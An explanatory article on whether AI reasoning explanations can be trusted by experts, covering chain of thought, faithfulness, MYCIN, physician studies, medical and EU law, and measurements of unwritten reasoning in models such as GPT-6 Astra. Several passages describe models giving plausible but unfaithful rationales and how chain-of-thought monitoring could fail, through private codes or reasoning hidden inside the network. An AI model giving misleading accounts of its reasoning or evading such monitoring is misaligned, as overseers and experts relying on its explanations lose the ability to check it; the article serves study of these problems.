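# AI systems that explain their reasoning to experts: requirements and limits

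## What counts as an explanation of an AI system's reasoning

An explanation of an AI system's reasoning is a text that sets out steps leading to its answer. Systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn how to continue a passage from very large amounts of writing. Since about 2022, researchers have known that these programs solve harder problems when they write out intermediate steps first. Doctors, mathematicians and other specialists now read such steps when deciding whether to accept a diagnosis or a proof.

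An explanation of an AI system's answer can give good reasons for the answer, describe how the system arrived at it, or both. An expert can weigh the reasons without knowing anything about computers, but the description is a claim about how a machine worked. Readers can't tell from the text alone which of these it provides.

### From numbers to written steps

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token of its input into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer combines information from different lists and transforms them using weights, which are numbers set during training. The stack then outputs, for each token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. One run from input to these probabilities is called a forward pass. The model picks a token according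 to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text, so writing a paragraph takes hundreds of forward passes.

The computation inside a forward pass is not in English, and it has a limited number of sequential steps because each layer can build only on the results of earlier layers and the number of layers is finite. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how language models reason in several steps, describes network depth as the main bottleneck for reasoning that stays inside the network. Some designs raise this limit. According to a TechCrunch report carried in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), OpenAI's Astra model was to use "recurrent depth", a technique in which a network can send its intermediate results through the same layers several times before producing a token.

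A model can also get past the limit by writing out intermediate steps. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, gives the example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. To answer at once, a model would have to work out the result entirely inside the network. If it writes out its steps, it can start with 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147. Because 147 is now in the text, later forward passes take it in as input and can produce the next line, 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, and then 147 = 7 × 21, which leaves no remainder, so the answer is 21. Pan and colleagues compare such written steps to an external memory.

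A model's chain of thought is the series of steps it writes before its final answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought. During this training, the model attempts many problems, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI tells developers to expect from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem.

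A chain of thought is text that a person can read, and it is also part of the model's computation, because later forward passes take it as input. But each token is produced by a separate forward pass, and the text shows none of the computation inside those passes.

### Which text the expert sees

People use "the model's reasoning" to refer to three different texts. The raw trace is the chain of thought exactly as the model generated it. The summary is a rewritten version of the trace that many products show instead. A post-hoc explanation is an account the model writes after giving its answer, for example when a user asks "why?"

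Few outside experts see a raw reasoning trace from a leading American system. Anthropic does not offer developers raw traces, but they can request a summary. Its newer models return no reasoning text without such a request, and several of them may refuse to spell out their internal reasoning in the answer. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning tokens and provides a summary on request, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the same arrangement for Gemini. A hospital that built a diagnostic tool on one of these services could show its doctors at most a summary of the model's reasoning.

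According to *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), a page for Amazon Web Services customers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models return only a summary.

Some developers do provide the raw chain of thought. The Chinese developer DeepSeek returns it with the answer, as described in DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, also give it to the people who run them. But OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) advises against showing it to end users, since it may contain harmful material or reveal confidential instructions from the product's developer. The company recommends showing a summary instead, with a second model reviewing the content and blocking anything harmful.

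These are reasonable grounds for caution, but acting on them makes the reasoning harder to check. At Anthropic, a different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it, so the summary plays no part in producing the answer. Anthropic states that summarization keeps the key ideas. That may well be true, but a reader without the original cannot check it. A long trace can contain false starts and abandoned approaches, and a doctor might particularly want to know that the model considered a second diagnosis and dropped it. The tidy lines about 1071 and 462 are an example of summarized thinking.

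A model generates a post-hoc explanation the same way it generates any other text, by continuing the conversation so far, including its own answer. This process does not guarantee that the explanation matches the computation that produced the answer. A worked explanation inside a final answer is a borderline case, because the model may have already reached its conclusion in a hidden chain of thought before generating the text the user sees.

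### Convincing, faithful, readable, checkable

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers were conflating two properties of an explanation: plausibility, which is how convincing it seems to a human reader, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the output. Both terms were already in use, but many papers did not make clear which property they had tested. Jacovi and Goldberg's contribution was to insist on measuring the two separately.

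The distinction means that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Even eminent experts who rate a rationale are measuring its plausibility.

An explanation can help people make better decisions even if it does not reflect how the system reached its answer, so better decisions do not show that the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights parts of its input as the supposed basis for its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon put more trust in answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, but the highlights would reveal nothing about which words the system had used.

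Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any human-readable explanation approximates the underlying process and loses information, so a determined critic will always find a case where the two differ. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose asking whether a method is faithful enough for a particular task or kind of input. Some definitions strictly limit what an explanation may omit. *ReFIne* (2025), which presents a method for training reasoning models, requires a faithful trace to state every condition that influenced the solution. By that standard, a trace containing only accurate statements can still be unfaithful if it leaves out one of those conditions.

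Legibility is how easily a given reader can follow the text. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) distinguishes it from faithfulness and questions whether either is guaranteed. It argues that English may be unable to convey every nuance of a neural network's decision, and that there is no specific reason why the written chain of thought must match the true process.

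Reasoning is checkable if a given checker, with a reasonable amount of effort, accepts it when it is correct and rejects it when it is incorrect. The checker must do both, because one who rejects everything lets no errors through but is useless. *ReFIne* treats both following an argument and verifying it as part of interpretability, but a reader can follow an argument without being able to verify it. For example, a patient may easily read a paragraph about drug interactions but have no way to verify its claims.

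A fifth term, monitorability, concerns a related problem. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines it as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends reading chains of thought for signs of an intent to misbehave, but acknowledges that this will miss some cases. Someone monitoring a system in this way wants to know what it is trying to do, whereas a dermatologist using one mostly wants to know whether the diagnosis is right.

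### One rash, three sentences

Take an invented case. A woman has a ring-shaped rash on the back of her hand, and her clinic's AI system gives the diagnosis as granuloma annulare, a harmless inflammation of the skin. It offers this rationale:

1. The rash is a ring with a raised edge, on the back of the hand.
2. Its surface is smooth, with no scale.
3. Ringworm, a fungal infection that also forms rings, normally has a scaly edge, so granuloma annulare is the likelier diagnosis.

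A dermatologist who can see and touch the patient's skin can check in a minute whether the first two steps are true of this patient, though she might miss fine scale in a photograph. The third step is a fair generalization about ringworm, but whether it holds for this patient depends on facts that the rationale does not mention.

The dermatologist needs medical knowledge to judge whether the conclusion follows. Other conditions form rings too, and "likelier" is about the strongest word the three steps can support. So far she has needed no information about the AI system, and she could have checked a medical student's note in the same way.

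Whether the model relied on what it wrote is a separate question. If it would have given the same diagnosis for a scaly rash, then the smooth surface made no difference to its answer, even if the second step describes the hand accurately. Neither expertise in dermatology nor rereading the three sentences helps answer this question.

Readers differ in how much of a rationale they can check. The patient can understand every word and check part of it by looking at her own hand, but she has no way of knowing how often ringworm appears without scale. The dermatologist can easily check the medicine, but she can tell no better than her patient what happened inside the network.

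In the first variant, the text stays the same, but the referral letter from the woman's family doctor contains the words "probably granuloma annulare", and the model's answer follows the letter. If the letter had suggested ringworm, the model would have answered ringworm. All three steps are still true, the conclusion still follows from them, and the woman does have granuloma annulare. The rationale is sound but unfaithful. Researchers have documented this pattern in real models.

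This patient is not harmed, because the dermatologist has checked the steps and now has her own grounds for the diagnosis. But she wrongly believes that the system gave her a second opinion, when it only repeated the family doctor's. When a letter is wrong, the system's rationale for the wrong answer may look just as good as this one did.

In the second variant there is no letter, and the model really did rely on the absence of scale. But the woman has ringworm, and she has been putting a steroid cream on the rash for three weeks. Steroid creams can suppress the scale of ringworm while the infection continues, so the model's rationale is faithful but wrong. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for judging the faithfulness of individual chains of thought, likewise counts a chain with a mistake as faithful if it truthfully represents flawed but genuine reasoning. Faithfulness is useful here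 because it shows exactly which inference failed. A dermatologist who notices how much the diagnosis depends on the absence of scale may think to ask about creams. One who does not might prescribe more steroid, a common treatment for granuloma annulare that can make ringworm worse.

The three sentences are identical in all these versions, and equally plausible and legible. The patient's history is enough to detect the second variant, but detecting the first requires evidence about the model rather than the patient.

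Faithfulness hardly matters when the reader can check the whole argument. Mathematicians, for example, accept a proof if it holds up, however its author found it. But people often consult an AI system about things they cannot fully check, and then they treat its rationale as evidence of how far to trust the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's actual reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there. Regulators who demand explanations have to decide whether they want an argument that supports the answer or a faithful account of how the system reached it.

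The explanation on a dermatologist's screen is usually a summary of a raw trace, which records only some of the system's numerical computation. The dermatologist reads part of this text and decides whether to prescribe or look again. Information can be lost at each step. The trace may leave out a referral letter that influenced the computation, the summary may omit a rejected diagnosis that appears in the trace, and a hurried reader may miss the word "normally". Which of these losses matters depends on the decision and what the person making it needs to find in the text.

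## What a domain expert needs in order to check reasoning

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that helped doctors identify the bacteria behind serious infections and choose antibiotics. MYCIN was an expert system, meaning that it reasoned from if-then rules, which its developers had written with the help of physicians. Because the rules were readable, the program could show a doctor exactly which ones it had used. These explanations were faithful, but people often could not tell from them whether the rules made medical sense.

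### A faithful record of the rules

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked for rules with conclusions about the organism's identity. It then tried to determine whether their conditions held, either by applying further rules or by asking the doctor. It recorded each goal, and the rules it had tried, in a tree.

When MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type WHY. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives an example in which the program asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. In reply to WHY, it prints its current goal, finding the organism's category, and the rule it is trying to apply. Three of the rule's conditions already hold: the organism is gram-negative (the result of a staining test), rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. If the patient also did not catch the infection in hospital,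 there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a weight of 0.8, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria.

If the doctor asks WHY a second time, MYCIN moves up the tree to the rule that needs the category, while HOW moves down the tree. If she asks how MYCIN established the organism's response to oxygen, it cites rule 27. If she asks about the staining test, it cites her own answer to question 11.

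MYCIN printed the same rules it had run, translated into English with templates, so its developers did not have to wonder whether the explanation matched the computation.

### What the record left out

In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, edited from a 1983 article, William Clancey describes connecting MYCIN's rules to GUIDON, a program for tutoring medical students. He was surprised by how little MYCIN's explanations could do for a student. The rules left out the medical reasons behind them and the strategy for using them.

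One of MYCIN's rules was not to prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight. The drug settles in developing bones and teeth and can permanently discolor the teeth. MYCIN could show that it had applied the rule, but it had no record of the reason. A doctor who knows the reason can tell when to make an exception. For example, US health authorities recommend doxycycline, a related drug, for children of any age with suspected Rocky Mountain spotted fever, because that infection can be fatal.

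MYCIN could not explain its strategy either. One of its rules for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, led the program to establish that the patient had meningitis before asking whether the cause was bacterial. The rule's author had chosen that order but had not recorded why. The order of the rules themselves often had no medical reason. MYCIN tried them in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them, so it could look into alcoholism before steroid use because rule 535 came before rule 543. A doctor might reasonably but wrongly take the order of the questions as a sign of which causes were more likely.

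An explanation that gives reasons has to stop somewhere. An explanation of the tetracycline rule can go on to the molecules involved and eventually to the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey observed that readers feel satisfied once an explanation connects to something they already know. But their satisfaction doesn't reliably show that the explanation is true. To remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis, medical students have long imagined bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have discredited this account, although it still helps students remember a useful rule.

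The physicians could not always fill the gaps either. When Clancey's team asked them to justify rules they believed and followed, they very often could not, or offered slow, tentative rationalizations. In his view, experts skip the steps that stay the same from case to case. Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey described such justifications as post-hoc design rationales. They help later readers understand why someone wrote a rule, but they do not prove that the rule is correct.

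William Swartout, a computer scientist at MIT, tried to fix this problem with a system called XPLAIN, which he also described in 1983. He worked on software that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is toxic at doses not far above the useful ones. He wrote down causal facts about the drug and the heart, together with general principles of treatment, and an automatic programmer derived the advice program from them and recorded the derivation. If a doctor wanted to know why the program asked about a patient's calcium level, XPLAIN could find the reason in that record. High calcium and digitalis both make the heart more prone to a dangerous rhythm, so a patient with high calcium should get a lower dose.

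XPLAIN could give reasons because Swartout had supplied them before the advice program existed. His method does not work for language models, because their developers train the weights on text instead of deriving them from stated principles. A language model's strengths are roughly the opposite of MYCIN's. It will readily write that tetracycline can stain teeth, but nothing in its design guarantees that this fact influenced its advice.

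### What physicians looked for in 2026

In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how physicians judge the clinical reasoning of language models. Five senior physicians wrote nine cases from several specialties. For each case, three physicians with different levels of expertise and six language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, questioned a simulated patient, gave a diagnosis, explained their reasoning and proposed treatment. The researchers then put all the analyses into a uniform style.

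Eleven physicians read the analyses, thought aloud and explained in interviews how they judged them. From these interviews the researchers drew seven criteria:

- whether the questions to the patient followed a clinical logic
- whether the diagnosis was correct
- whether it covered complications and other conditions
- whether the reasoning was sound
- whether the treatment was appropriate
- whether the treatment was comprehensive
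- whether the whole analysis was clinically acceptable, meaning that a doctor could act on it in practice

A new group of 37 physicians then scored the nine analyses of each case on these criteria and ranked them. All seven criteria affected the rankings. In one statistical model, clinical acceptability had the largest effect (a coefficient of 0.58, ignoring its sign), followed by the logic of the questions (0.44), the accuracy of the diagnosis (0.36) and the soundness of the reasoning (0.33). Some physicians in the interviews had insisted that a correct diagnosis matters most, but the process counted for more in the rankings than those comments suggest.

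The coefficients need careful reading because clinical acceptability is itself an overall verdict, so it is bound to track the overall ranking. Scores for accuracy and for sound reasoning were also strongly correlated (0.76). The physicians could see reference answers as they scored, whereas a doctor with a real patient has none and must rely more on the reasoning.

The physicians often objected to missing evidence. In one case, a model suggested tuberculosis without asking about the relevant tests. In a rare neurological case, Gemini 2.5 Pro found the correct diagnosis, which most of the other models and physicians had missed, but its reasoning was incoherent and did not support the answer. Physicians also noticed when a model overlooked a crucial fact about the patient. One model, for example, proposed a large infusion of fluid for someone with a kidney injury after heart failure, which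 a weakened heart cannot handle. The physicians raised these objections even though Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 ranked slightly above the senior specialists overall.

None of the seven criteria concerns faithfulness. There is also no separate criterion for stated uncertainty or reading time, perhaps because the physicians in the study, unlike doctors at work, were paid to read each analysis and were given the answers.

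### Seven requirements

The experience with MYCIN, together with this later research, suggests seven requirements for reasoning that an expert is supposed to check.

1. The reader can look up the evidence. Otherwise she has to take the premises on trust, however good the argument built on them. To test this, pick statements at random and see whether she can find each one in the patient's record or the cited source, and whether the source supports it.
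2. The conclusion follows from the steps. True statements can stand next to a conclusion that they do not support. As a test, give a second expert the steps without the conclusion and ask what follows from them.
3. The reasoning includes the facts that decide the case. One missing fact, such as a weak heart, can reverse a recommendation. Ask independent specialists which facts would change the advice, then see whether the rationale deals with each of them.
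4. The detail suits the reader. A pharmacologist and a parent need different accounts of the tetracycline rule. A good test is to have intended readers apply the reasoning to a slightly different case, such as a child with a life-threatening infection and no other suitable drug.
5. The reasoning states how uncertain the conclusion is, in terms with a defined meaning. A doctor might order another test at 60 percent confidence and start treatment at 99. The weights in MYCIN's causal rules mixed the strength of the evidence with the importance of considering a diagnosis, so a reader could not treat 0.8 as a probability. To test a system that gives probabilities, collect the answers that it rated at 80 percent and count how many were right.
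6. Checking takes an affordable amount of time. If it takes longer than working out the answer unaided, a busy expert will skip it. Time the intended readers under working conditions, and record how many errors they catch as well as how fast they finish.
7. The reasoning is faithful. This matters whenever the reader relies on the system as well as on the argument. Change a fact that the rationale presents as decisive and see whether the answer changes, then do the same with a fact that it leaves out.

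*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested a system in a primary care clinic. The researchers withheld the system's reasoning traces from the doctors, largely because the traces were too long to review before seeing patients. When the researchers analyzed the traces, they found that the model's confidence grew as conversations went on but had no association with the accuracy of its diagnoses. That rising confidence could have misled a doctor who found time to read a trace.

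The requirements can conflict. Every added source, caveat and intermediate step takes time to read, but a summary may omit the fact that decides the case. Putting the main reasons first and linking to the supporting evidence helps, but someone still has to choose the main reasons.

### When faithfulness matters

Suppose a model gives 21 as the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, with this proof: 1071 = 21 × 51 and 462 = 21 × 22, and 51 and 22 have no common factor, because 51 = 3 × 17 and 22 = 2 × 11. Anyone who knows some arithmetic can check this in a minute. The proof is equally good whether the model calculated the number, recalled it from training or guessed it. A reader can accept the argument on its merits because all the premises and steps are on the page.

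An omitted fact can undermine a diagnosis even when every stated step is true, as the steroid cream did in the rash example. A valid proof doesn't have this problem, because no further fact about 1071 will make 21 the wrong answer.

A diagnosis also involves weighing evidence, and explanations often don't show how it was weighed. In the rationale for the rash, the conclusion was that granuloma annulare was "likelier" than ringworm, with no estimate of how much likelier. Suppose, with invented figures, that the two conditions are equally common among such patients, and that the rash is smooth in 90 percent of granuloma annulare cases but only 10 percent of ringworm cases. A smooth rash then makes granuloma annulare nine times as likely as ringworm. If steroid cream raises the share of smooth rashes in ringworm to 45 percent but doesn't change the share in granuloma annulare, then for a patient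 who has used the cream, a smooth rash makes granuloma annulare only twice as likely.

With those figures on the page, the dermatologist can look up each one and redo the calculation. She can also see why the cream matters. The diagnosis is now much more like the proof, and she has less need to know how the model arrived at it.

Most rationales contain no such figures. The dermatologist can then weigh the findings herself, relying on her own judgement and using the model as a checklist. Or she can give some weight to the model's verdict, perhaps because the model has done well on difficult cases. She is then relying on a weighing that she cannot see. The rationale helps her assess that weighing only if it reflects what drove the answer, and that may have been the referral letter.

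The same problem arises when people use an explanation to predict how a system will behave. A clinic deciding whether to use the system for its next thousand patients needs to know what the system's answers depend on, and it cannot learn that from a sound argument about one rash. Even a perfect proof about 1071 and 462 does not guarantee that the model will get the next pair of numbers right, although a reader can check the next proof too.

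The clinic can do without explanations here and measure how often the system is right, as long as future patients resemble the ones in the test. Doctors likewise prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work, because trials showed that they do. But if every test patient came with a referral letter, a high score is weak evidence of how well the system will do with patients who walk in without one. A faithful explanation could have helped the clinic notice this difference.

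Doctors' own reasons are not always faithful either. Clancey noted that physicians use a causal argument to "prove" a diagnosis they have already made. But patients also trust doctors because they have training and a track record, and because a colleague can examine the same patient. An AI system whose rationales are no more faithful than a doctor's needs comparable support from other evidence.

The reliability of a proof's source can matter too. A mathematician who checks only part of a very long proof takes the rest on trust, unless software has verified every step.

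### What the law asks for

US law on medical software includes a rule close to the idea of checking an argument on its merits. The 21st Century Cures Act (2016) exempts decision support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that the software is intended to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance issued on 29 January 2026. The guidance is not binding, and developers may satisfy the law in other ways.

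The FDA recommends that developers identify the software's inputs and sources and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. It also recommends showing doctors how the logic applied to their patient, such as how the patient's data matched the criteria in a practice guideline, and whether any expected data were missing. Developers should put the most relevant information first to avoid information overload. The agency excludes software for urgent decisions because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. These recommendations do not include a test of whether a model's written reasons match its computation.

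A system can explain its reasoning clearly and still not qualify for the exemption. Software that analyzes medical images remains a device, so a system that diagnosed the rash from a photograph would be regulated as one. Software that advises patients instead of professionals is also a device.

European data protection law protects the person a decision affects. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (Court of Justice of the European Union, Case C-203/22, 2025), an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

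According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company responsible must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell the customer how much different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not a sufficient explanation. A company that invokes trade secrets must show the information to the competent authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

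The phrase "actually applied" in effect requires the explanation to be faithful. If the score depended on the customer's address, a plausible account of why people with low incomes miss payments would not meet that requirement. However, the right concerns automated decisions, so it would not normally apply when a dermatologist considers a program's suggestion and then makes her own decision.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), can apply even when a person makes the final decision. It covers decisions that an organization bases on a high-risk AI system's output, if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone who considers them harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organization to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right extends to most of the systems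 listed in Annex III of the Act, which include those used for recruitment, credit scoring and emergency triage of patients. Ordinary diagnostic software is not listed, so Article 86 would not help the woman with the rash.

Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postpones the rules on high-risk systems. For systems in Annex III, the new date is 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

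While the change was still a proposal, the European Commission addressed its effect on Article 86 in slides that the Council of the European Union circulated as *Omnibus VII* (2025). The Commission said the article might already apply during the postponement but would have no practical effect, because no system would yet count as high-risk. The adopted regulation postpones the same part of the Act, so on the Commission's reading people will be able to use the right from 2 December 2027.

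The three rules cover different parts of the list:

| Requirement | FDA guidance | Case C-203/22 | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence can be looked up | Yes: inputs and sources | Partly: personal data used | No |
| Conclusion follows from the steps | Partly: logic applied to the patient | No | No |
| Decisive facts included | Yes: no material information omitted from the inputs | Yes: which data, and how the company used them | Yes: main elements of the decision |
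| Detail suits the reader | Yes: plain language | Yes: understandable to the person affected | Yes: "clear and meaningful" |
| Uncertainty stated | Yes: unknowns and validation results | No | No |
| Affordable checking time | Yes: no urgent uses, no overload | Partly: a concise explanation | No |
| Faithfulness | Partly: general method described | Yes: procedure "actually applied" | Partly: the system's role in the decision |

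The FDA's guidance and the Court's judgment differ most on faithfulness, and the difference suits the people they serve. A doctor who follows the guidance reaches her own conclusion, so she mainly needs evidence and steps she can check. The Austrian customer had to contest a conclusion a machine had already reached. To satisfy the Court, a company that made such decisions with a language model would need grounds for believing that the chain of thought it handed over described what the model had done.

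## Why models write out steps, and how much they now do without writing

There is more reason to believe that a chain of thought describes what a model did if the model could not have found the answer without it. A forward pass allows only a limited number of sequential steps, so a model has to write out intermediate steps when a calculation is long enough. But newer models can do far more than older ones before they need to write anything out.

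### Following a chain of look-ups

Suppose a prompt lists eight numbered boxes, each containing the number of another box:

| Box | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains | 6 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

The task is to open box 1, then the box whose number is inside it, and so on until five boxes are open. The numbers found are 6, 3, 5, 8 and 2, and the last of these is the answer. Each look-up depends on the one before.

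If each layer of a network did one look-up, a four-layer network could not answer in a single forward pass. But it could write 6, read the 6 along with the rest of the prompt, write 3, and continue until it reached 2. With enough room to write, the same four layers could follow a chain of a thousand boxes.

In a faster method, a layer can work on all the boxes at once, matching each box with the number two look-ups ahead (box 1 with 3, box 6 with 5, box 3 with 8). The next layer can combine these matches to reach four look-ups ahead, and the one after that can reach eight. Ten layers could cover about a thousand look-ups if training happened to produce this method. Researchers therefore can't tell how many reasoning steps a particular model can do from its number of layers alone, and have to measure it.

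*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, proves a more general result about the transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading language models. A single forward pass can solve only problems that can also be solved by a certain kind of circuit, with many parts working in parallel but a fixed number of layers. Most complexity theorists believe such circuits cannot solve some quite simple serial problems, although this was unproved when the paper appeared.

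*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), by the same two researchers, shows how the benefit of writing out steps depends on the number of steps. If that number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the steps help very little. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can imitate any machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and has a fixed number of states. If it can grow as any polynomial in the length, such as its square or cube, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which is the usual mathematical definition of a feasible problem.

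In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023), Guhao Feng, Bohang Zhang and colleagues studied arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations, both from school mathematics. Under a similar unproved assumption, a transformer of fixed depth that answers at once must grow faster than any polynomial as the problems get longer. A transformer of constant size is enough if it can write out its working.

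These theorems are about problems of unlimited length and networks with ideal weights. They prove that a limit exists, but don't show whether a given model can diagnose a rash or solve a particular equation without writing out steps.

### Reasoning that has to be written

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by about 40 researchers led by Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, bases a safety argument on this limit. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only as a written token. A task with enough serial steps therefore forces the model to use its text as working memory, and people can normally read that text.

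The argument depends on four conditions:

- The task needs more serial steps than the network can carry out in one pass.
- The words have their ordinary meaning. A model could in principle use them as a private code. The researchers expect models to keep to normal language by default because they learned from human writing, but warn that training which rewards only correct answers could weaken this habit.
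- The model has to write down the part of the reasoning that the reader cares about. It might write out a long calculation and settle another matter inside the network.
- The network's design keeps the limit in place. Some experimental designs carry out long reasoning on lists of numbers and might not need words at all.

Even when a task does not meet the first condition, a model may write out steps because it tends to. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* distinguishes this propensity from necessity and describes monitoring that relies on propensity as generally not robust. A change in training, such as a penalty for long reasoning, could make a model skip steps it used to write.

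Whether a model needed its written steps affects how much they reveal about the model to an expert reading them. If it needed them, at least some of the text helped produce the answer. If it didn't, the steps may still have helped, or the model may have reached its answer before writing them.

### Measuring unwritten reasoning in minutes

*Think Fast*, a paper from June 2026, measures how much a model can do without a chain of thought, using human time as the unit. The researchers took questions from a wide range of benchmarks, or standard tests, estimated how long a person would need for each one, and required the model to answer immediately. Most of the tests require a single-token answer, so the model does all the work in one forward pass. A few require longer answers, such as a short program, which let the model do some of the work as it writes.

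The researchers then fitted a curve to the results. If t is the time a person needs, the model's chance of success is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

where s sets how steeply success falls as questions get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is called the 50 percent time horizon. The method corrects for lucky guesses and gives every benchmark equal weight.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a horizon of 3.0 minutes, meaning that it answers about half of the questions that take a person that long. The estimate is rough, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 50 seconds to 62 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers predicted that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

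OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Four days later, the same researchers ran it on 37 of their benchmarks and published the results in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*. They instructed Astra not to plan or check anything and to begin its reply with the final answer. The records showed essentially no hidden reasoning tokens.

Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, with a median gain of 12 percentage points. Some of the scores, in percent:

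| Test, answered without a chain of thought | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 64 | 89 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (working out a rule from example grids) | 28 | 92 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (a harder version) | 1 | 55 |
| Chains of look-ups | 63 | 100 |
| Sally-Anne (tracking what people in a story believe) | 59 | 99 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
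| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3 | 15 |

The comparison is not exact because the researchers gave Astra a different instruction and took one answer per question instead of eight. They doubt that these differences changed the results much, and they could hardly explain a rise from 1 to 55 percent. Many of the biggest gains came on tasks that need several steps in a row. Astra followed chains of up to ten look-ups without an error, but it still failed most sudoku and KenKen puzzles, which people usually solve by filling in a grid bit by bit.

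### The dispute over Astra's horizon

Astra did too well for the method to estimate its horizon reliably. It scored at least 98 percent on ten of the benchmarks, and the suite had few long questions that it could fail. The fitted curve put the horizon at two and a half hours, but the confidence interval had no meaningful upper end because there was so little evidence of where success drops off.

The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks of questions that would take a person between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would get all of them wrong. This brought the estimate down to about 19 minutes. When they instead left out every benchmark that Astra had saturated, they got 9 minutes, which is probably too low because it discards the model's best results. Overall, they judge that the horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes and almost certainly between 8 minutes and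 an hour.

A reader of the post objected to the imaginary benchmarks. He argued that if adding them changes the estimate, the assumption that Astra scores zero on them must conflict with what the curve predicts from the real data, and he asked what other evidence supported that assumption. A researcher replied that the curve predicts little when a model gets nearly everything right, and that Astra already fails many short puzzles, so it would surely fail much longer ones. He or she conceded that the approach was "not super principled".

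It seems safe to assume that Astra can't do several days' work in a single pass. The number of imaginary benchmarks is harder to defend, and the estimate depends heavily on it. If the imaginary questions start at two hours, adding one benchmark gives a median estimate of 1.1 hours, adding three gives 39 minutes, and adding twenty gives 16 minutes.

The dispute matters less for what Astra can do reliably. Astra can solve some surprisingly long problems without writing, but it is dependable only on short ones. The same curves put its 80 percent horizon, the length of question it gets right four times out of five, at 1 minute without the imaginary benchmarks and 1.5 minutes with them.

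Astra's horizon also varies greatly by subject. In separate estimates for each benchmark, the median was 24 minutes for competition mathematics and 15 seconds for KenKen. Half of the 16 benchmarks with usable estimates had horizons below two or three minutes, which is close to GPT-5.5's overall figure, but the 16 exclude the tests on which Astra was nearly perfect.

### Filler that helps

The researchers also added a meaningless count, "1, 2, 3" and so on, after each question and again required an immediate answer. On competition mathematics, 10 numbers raised Astra's score by 2 percentage points, 100 numbers by about 10 and 500 numbers by 12. Using 1,000 numbers brought no further gain. The filler helped slightly on advanced science questions and made Astra worse on a test of numerical strategy.

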